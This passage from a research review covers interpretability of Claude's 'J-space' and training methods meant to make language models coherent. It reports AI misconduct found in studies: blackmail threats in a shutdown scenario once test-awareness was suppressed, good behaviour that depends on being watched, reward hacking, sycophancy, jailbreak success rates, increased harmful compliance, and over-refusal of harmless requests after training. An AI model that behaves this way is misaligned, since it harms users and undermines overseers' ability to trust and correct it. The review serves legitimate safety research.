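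The J-space affected much more than the next word. When Sonnet 4.5 had to say how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the pattern for "spider" appeared in its middle layers. The researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

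The model might also have represented the spider in other ways. To check, the researchers built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the J-lens, then divided it into the part inside the J-space and the part outside. The inside part accounted for about 10–15% of the representation's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted on 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part did so on 28% of trials, and on 6% when they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at a later layer.

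A workspace should make the same information available for many purposes. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the pattern for one country, month, animal or number with another and asked four kinds of question about each. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answer for the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the change would have affected at most one answer if Claude stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

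This is the most direct evidence so far that a large model has the kind of state that coherence requires. It also counts against the view that each of a model's answers comes from an unrelated mechanism. But the swap gave the predicted answer in only 76 of 192 trials across the categories, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may use patterns the J-lens doesn't pick up, since the lens mainly detects concepts that correspond to a single word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary.

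### What lies outside the workspace

The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. To find out what the rest can do alone, the researchers removed the strongest J-space patterns at every point in the text. According to Anthropic, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to nearly zero.

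For some tasks, a model can use the same information through a different internal pathway. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The results were similar for eight passages.

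In another experiment, the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width. It broke its lines at about the right place, although no character count appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the count did appear, and the model answered 46. Replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke its lines.

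So the model doesn't use a single internal state for everything that depends on the language of a passage or the length of a line. One account could still cover these cases if it included a rule for which tasks use the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that reports and flexible reasoning use it, while automatic processing doesn't. To apply this rule to a new task, researchers would need to know in advance whether the task is automatic. Gurnee and colleagues say this isn't always obvious, and propose that independence from the J-space could itself serve as the definition of "automatic". The rule would then be true by definition, and couldn't predict whether a new task uses the J-space.

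The lens has already helped researchers investigate whether a model behaves well only because it thinks it is being tested, which behaviour alone can't settle. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, Claude acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and related patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Anthropic concludes that its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. Suppressing several patterns at once could also have disrupted the model's judgement in other ways, so the result supports this conclusion without proving it.

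These results come from Anthropic's research on its own models, though it has released code so that others can apply the lens to open models. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, give some outside scrutiny in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They report that Anthropic's paper was still changing while they discussed it with one of the company's researchers, partly in response to their queries. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that Claude has the full structure that the theory attributes to the brain.

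### How much of a frontier model researchers have explained

Researchers don't appear to have published a figure for how much of any frontier model they have explained. The 10% limit on the J-space measures how much of the variation in the activations lies there, not how much has been explained, and researchers can't fully explain what happens even inside it. They also have no agreed way to calculate such a figure. Counting components, behaviours, or the bits of surprise that an explanation removes could give very different answers.

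Researchers have partial explanations of some of the Claude models' abilities, such as adding numbers, checking simple statements and planning rhymes, and evidence of a workspace that many tasks share. They don't have a single account that joins these together and predicts what a model will do in general. ARC uses a much stricter standard than these explanations meet. By that standard, the largest network it had more or less fully understood as of January 2026 had 32 parameters, while frontier models have many billions.

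## Can coherence be trained or built into a model?

Some researchers try to make a model more coherent, instead of searching a finished model for a single explanation of its behaviour. The simplest methods train the model to give matching answers. Other methods train its activations to match, make its judgements support one another, teach it to describe itself, or design the network to compute with concepts that people can name.

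### Training a model to ignore a hint

If a user writes "I like answer A, but what do you think?" before a multiple-choice question, many models become more likely to choose A, even when A is wrong. This is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tests two ways of reducing it.

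Chua and colleagues had devised the simpler one, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). The model first answers a plain question x, giving an answer y. The researchers then add a hint to the question, making x′, and fine-tune the model to maximise

log p_θ(y | x′)

so that it gives the same answer with the hint as without it. Nobody has to supply correct answers, because the targets are the model's own. For the same reason, the method can't correct a mistake that the model also makes without a hint.

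Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, minimises the average of

‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²

where h(x′) is the model's activations on the question with the hint and h₀(x) is the original model's activations on the plain question. The average covers every layer, but only the text after the hint, which both prompts share. Including earlier text made the training unstable.

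The researchers first checked that matching activations could work. They copied activations from plain questions into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the same questions with hints. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying. Copying activations at just one layer raised the figure only to 65%, so the hint seems to affect the answer through many layers.

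The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer after training, and how it did on the MMLU general knowledge questions without hints.

| Model | Avoided wrong answer: before | BCT | ACT | MMLU: before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
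| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

Both methods improved the Gemma models by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve and gained much less. General ability hardly changed in most cases, partly because the models learned from their own answers. When the researchers instead fine-tuned Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much weaker model, its MMLU accuracy fell to 66.4%.

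They also tried both methods on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model will comply. On one test, BCT cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT only cut it to 52.2%. But BCT also made Gemini more likely to refuse harmless requests that merely looked suspicious. It answered 73.1% of a set of such requests, down from 98.1%.

### The same answers from different mechanisms

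BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy by similar amounts but changed the models differently. In Gemma 3 4B, training the answers to match (BCT) moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, while training the activations to match (ACT) barely raised the probability of the matching answer. So a model can learn to give the same answer to two prompts while processing them less similarly than before. That would count as progress on the behavioural reading of coherence, but not on the mechanistic one.

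In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied the mechanism through which the hint affects the model's answer. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT and two related methods. One matches attention patterns. The other, from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran and colleagues, 2026), uses reinforcement learning to make the model give the hinted answer about as often with the hint as without it.

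Earlier work had identified a few attention heads that carry information from hints to the answer. Gupta and colleagues reset those heads in the trained models to the activations they would have had without the hint. This corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors that hints still caused, whereas resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The trained models therefore still used the old mechanism. Training had mainly reduced its influence, and ACT and attention matching seem to have done this partly by changing the input to those heads.

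How well the training worked also depended on where the hint appeared. Every training hint came before the question. When the researchers moved the hint to the end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of the harmful influence, and BCT made Llama follow wrong hints more than it had before training. The simple explanation that the trained models ignore users' guesses would therefore be wrong for many prompts. Applying BCT with hints in four positions made it work for hints at the end of the prompt too, but on Llama this halved the benefit for hints at the start.

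### When a different answer is justified

A model shouldn't always ignore what a user thinks. Suppose it gives option A a 50% chance of being right, B 30%, and C and D 10% each. The user is right 70% of the time and otherwise picks each wrong option equally often. If the user suggests B, Bayes' theorem raises the probability of B to

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 75%

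The model should therefore answer A without the hint and B with it. Both answers fit a single explanation, that the model weighs its own opinion against the user's reliability. Training it to give the same answer each time would remove a difference that was already coherent.

Gupta and colleagues found that consistency training removes such differences. They took questions that the models got wrong without a hint, and compared hints that named the correct answer with hints that named another wrong answer. Training reduced the influence of both by about the same amount. Across methods and models, the drop for correct hints minus the drop for wrong hints ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points. The papers that introduced the four methods had tested only wrong hints, so they could not have shown that correct hints lose influence too.

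The models had little reason to rely on hints, because only 239 of the 1,213 training hints were right. That is about 20%, slightly worse than random guessing among four options. Using the correct answers to decide which of the model's answers to keep, correct or discard didn't solve the problem. BCT then suppressed correct hints less, but it also protected less against wrong ones. The researchers point to a more promising approach by others, who made hints right half the time and rewarded correct answers whatever the hint. Those models kept the benefit of correct hints.

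### Becoming consistently wrong

Suppose a model gives the wrong answer to a yes/no question on 60% of attempts. Its developers repeatedly take the majority answer from five attempts, and train the model to give each answer as often as it wins the majority. After one round of training the model is wrong 68% of the time, after two 81%, and after three 95%. If it had started out wrong on 40% of attempts, three rounds would have reduced this to 5%. The training makes the model more consistent in both cases, but less accurate in the first.

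Africa and Mani studied this danger at the UK AI Security Institute in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned open models to misbehave, then applied seven consistency methods. The table shows the average change in the rate of misbehaviour, in percentage points, after ACT and BCT, with 20 runs for each combination.

| Behaviour | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | −55.2 | −48.5 |
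| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on misleading patterns in the data | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Both methods greatly reduced reward hacking but tended to increase sycophancy. The increase was not statistically reliable for BCT. These results are consistent with those of Irpan and colleagues, whose models usually gave good answers to plain questions. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so the answers they learned from were often sycophantic too.

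Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens behaviour that changes easily from one prompt to another and strengthens behaviour that stays the same. As evidence, they report that the training answers two versions of Llama gave to the same prompts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Their results don't fully support this explanation, because some of the effect had nothing to do with consistency. Simply fine-tuning models on one of their own answers to each prompt reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs. It did not increase sycophancy, so the increase seen with consistency training probably came from the extra steps that select or revise answers.

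These models were artificial, and developers may rarely start with one so sycophantic. Ordinary instruction training also protected models a lot. In two sizes of Llama, consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in the base versions but hardly changed it in the instruction-trained ones.

### Making a model's judgements fit together

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen and colleagues, 2025), compares a model's judgements about many different questions, whereas the methods above compare different versions of one question. For example, it might label 1,000 proposed answers to maths problems as correct or incorrect without being told which are correct.

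ICM looks for labels that predict one another well. If all the labels follow a single idea, such as mathematical correctness, a model that has seen most of them should be able to work out the rest. Random labels would give it nothing to learn. This property is called mutual predictability, and one can write it as

Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

where yᵢ is the label for item xᵢ and the sum runs over all items. The quiz machine with its 1,000 coin tosses would score very badly.

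ICM adds logical constraints because labelling everything "correct" would be enough to make the labels mutually predictable. For example, two different numerical answers to the same maths problem can't both be labelled correct.

ICM can't try every combination of labels, so the version for large datasets improves them gradually:

1. The pretrained model labels every item, and a correction step removes contradictions, preferring the more probable labels.
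2. The procedure divides the items at random into groups, keeping any that could contradict each other together.
3. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on the labels from all the other groups, has that copy relabel the group, and removes contradictions again.
4. It combines the new labels, trains the model on them, and repeats the process for a set number of rounds.

On several datasets, a base model trained on ICM's labels was about as accurate as one trained on the correct labels, according to Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, who later compared ICM with simpler methods.

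*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation in which coherence is the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours. The most coherent set of answers is then the one that takes the fewest bits to describe, given what the pretrained model already expects. This is close to the minimum description length principle. ICM therefore depends heavily on pretraining, because the pretrained model determines which patterns have short descriptions.

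ICM can therefore fail when the wrong idea is easier for the pretrained model to apply than the right one. For example, on questions where most people share the same misconceptions, "true" and "what most people believe" would each give predictable labels, and both could satisfy the constraints. Herrmann and Levinstein's objection about coherent fictional worlds applies here too. ICM also can't discover a preference that nothing in pretraining suggests, such as an editor's private dislike of stories set in winter.

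Even where it succeeds, it makes only one set of labels coherent. It doesn't check that a model's judgements about maths fit with its judgements about medicine, or that the same mechanism produces both.

### Training a model to describe itself

If a model could accurately describe its own behaviour, researchers might get an account of that behaviour from the model itself. Pres and colleagues treat this as another kind of consistency, between what a model does and what it writes about what it does. They cite work by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) on describing behavioural tendencies and by Li and colleagues (2025) on describing internal computations. Both groups checked the model's descriptions against its behaviour and fine-tuned the model on the accurate ones.

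Researchers can test a model's description of its own internal computations by intervening on them. For example, a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". Researchers copy activations from the same sentence about Rome into one layer and see whether the answer changes to "Italy". A model that describes its own computation correctly should be able to predict the result. Its prediction is much better evidence than a plausible explanation, because researchers can compare it with what happens inside the network.

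A model can also describe how reliable it is. Suppose it predicts that it will answer a question correctly with probability q, and its true success rate is p. If each attempt costs it (q − a)², where a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average cost is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, so the model does best by predicting its true success rate. If that rate is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for predicting 70% and 0.25 for predicting 90%. Unlike the other checks, this one requires researchers to know the correct answers.

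A model can describe its behaviour accurately even when that behaviour is incoherent. It might truthfully explain that it calls MSG harmful or safe depending on what the user calls it, and it could describe a thousand unrelated habits equally well. Pres and colleagues add that a description, like any account, is useful only if it is simpler than the behaviour it explains.

Developers can also do the reverse and train the model's behaviour to fit its description. A model that claims to be honest would then learn to act honestly in more situations. This could make the model itself more coherent, provided that the description is specific, because almost any behaviour is compatible with a vague one like "I try to be helpful".

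Pres and colleagues acknowledge that pushing this very far is risky. The most compact way for a model to satisfy many such constraints may be to develop a stable picture of itself, including how developers train and test it. A model with harmful goals could use that picture to behave well only under scrutiny. They reply that a model trained to describe itself faithfully might report its intentions. That is reassuring only if the model's descriptions stay accurate when it predicts that nobody will check them, but the training covers only descriptions that researchers can check.

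### Building named concepts into the network

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, builds part of the explanation into the network. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe its Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Most of the network is a transformer. Before it produces any text, a concept layer converts its activations into three components: concepts with names, concepts that the model has learned without names, and a residual for whatever is left. The score for each possible word is then a sum:

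score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

Suppose the word "flour" has a score of 5, of which 3 comes from the concept "cooking", 1.5 from unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the residual. Removing "cooking" from the sum would reduce the score to exactly 2. Because the model computes the score by adding these contributions, no separate method is needed to estimate the effect of removing one.

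Guide Labs needed text labelled with concepts to train such a network, so it built Atlas, a system that reduced hundreds of millions of tags to just over 33,000 concepts and labelled more than a trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Training then rewarded the model for predicting text and for making its concepts match the labels.

In Guide Labs' own measurements, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which were trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. In a series of other models, the loss in performance from the concept layer did not grow as computation increased, and scores on the company's interpretability measures improved. Outside researchers would need to repeat these comparisons, particularly since Guide Labs also chose the interpretability measures.

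The design does meet part of the mechanistic reading's requirements. A named concept pushes each score in the same direction whenever it is active, so "cooking" can't raise the score for "flour" in one context and lower it in another. This resembles Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion.

But the concept layer comes after most of the computation and contains only about 4% of the parameters. The sum explains exactly how the concepts affect the next word, which is the last step, but not yet how the transformer computed which concepts applied. Two separate mechanisms could both activate "cooking", and two contradictory answers could each have an exact breakdown. The unnamed concepts and the residual also need to be explained.

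Even a built-in explanation needs testing. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026) describes another kind of network, an image classifier that calculates a weight for each part of an image and adds up the weighted parts to reach a decision. One version classified simple shapes accurately, but its weights located the relevant shape hardly better than chance. Its early layers had already classified the image and passed the result through the weights in a form people couldn't interpret. Versions with a more suitable design for producing the weights located the shapes much better.

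An earlier version of the Guide Labs paper sets conditions that would help catch such cases. An explanation has to be part of the computation, agree with the effects of interventions, use terms that people understand, and account for enough of the prediction. The misleading image classifier's explanation was part of the computation but didn't use terms that people understand.

### Does consistency spread to behaviour that nobody trained?

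Training for coherence would be most useful if a model that became consistent in some areas also became more consistent in others. Online discussions of "coherentization", the idea of training language models to be internally coherent, include a proposal to test this on a small open model. Researchers would write several paraphrases of each prompt in a fixed set of harmless and safety-relevant prompts, then train the model so that its activations match across the paraphrases. They would then check whether it resisted jailbreaks better, even though no jailbreaks had appeared in training.

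Researchers don't appear to have published that exact experiment, and results from related ones are discouraging. Gupta and colleagues trained on one type of hint and tested five others, including a misleading fact and a series of wrong examples. The benefit was smaller for the new types, and BCT barely changed how often Llama followed them. The rate-matching method carried over best to the new types, but its result on Gemma was partly misleading, because the trained model answered D to 54% of questions without hints, and a model that favours D will seem to resist hints that name other letters.

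Africa and Mani found that their models complied with harmful requests more often after consistency training aimed at other behaviours. On a standard test scored from 0 to 1, the average rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. These models had already learned to misbehave in some way, so an ordinary model might respond differently.

The proposed test would also need a control group. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on its own answers to plain questions, without hints, and this alone reduced how often it followed the trained hint by about two thirds as much as BCT did. If a model resisted jailbreaks better after training on paraphrases, researchers would have to show that the same amount of fine-tuning without matching the paraphrases did not have the same effect.

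Researchers would also have to decide which kind of coherence to improve. A model trained to answer paraphrased questions consistently within one conversation might still contradict itself in the next, as the results on stated probabilities suggest. For a stronger test, researchers could teach a model one new fact and then ask it, in separate conversations, about consequences of that fact that were not in the training data. If training on paraphrases made those answers change together, researchers could then intervene on the model's activations to see whether the answers shared a mechanism.
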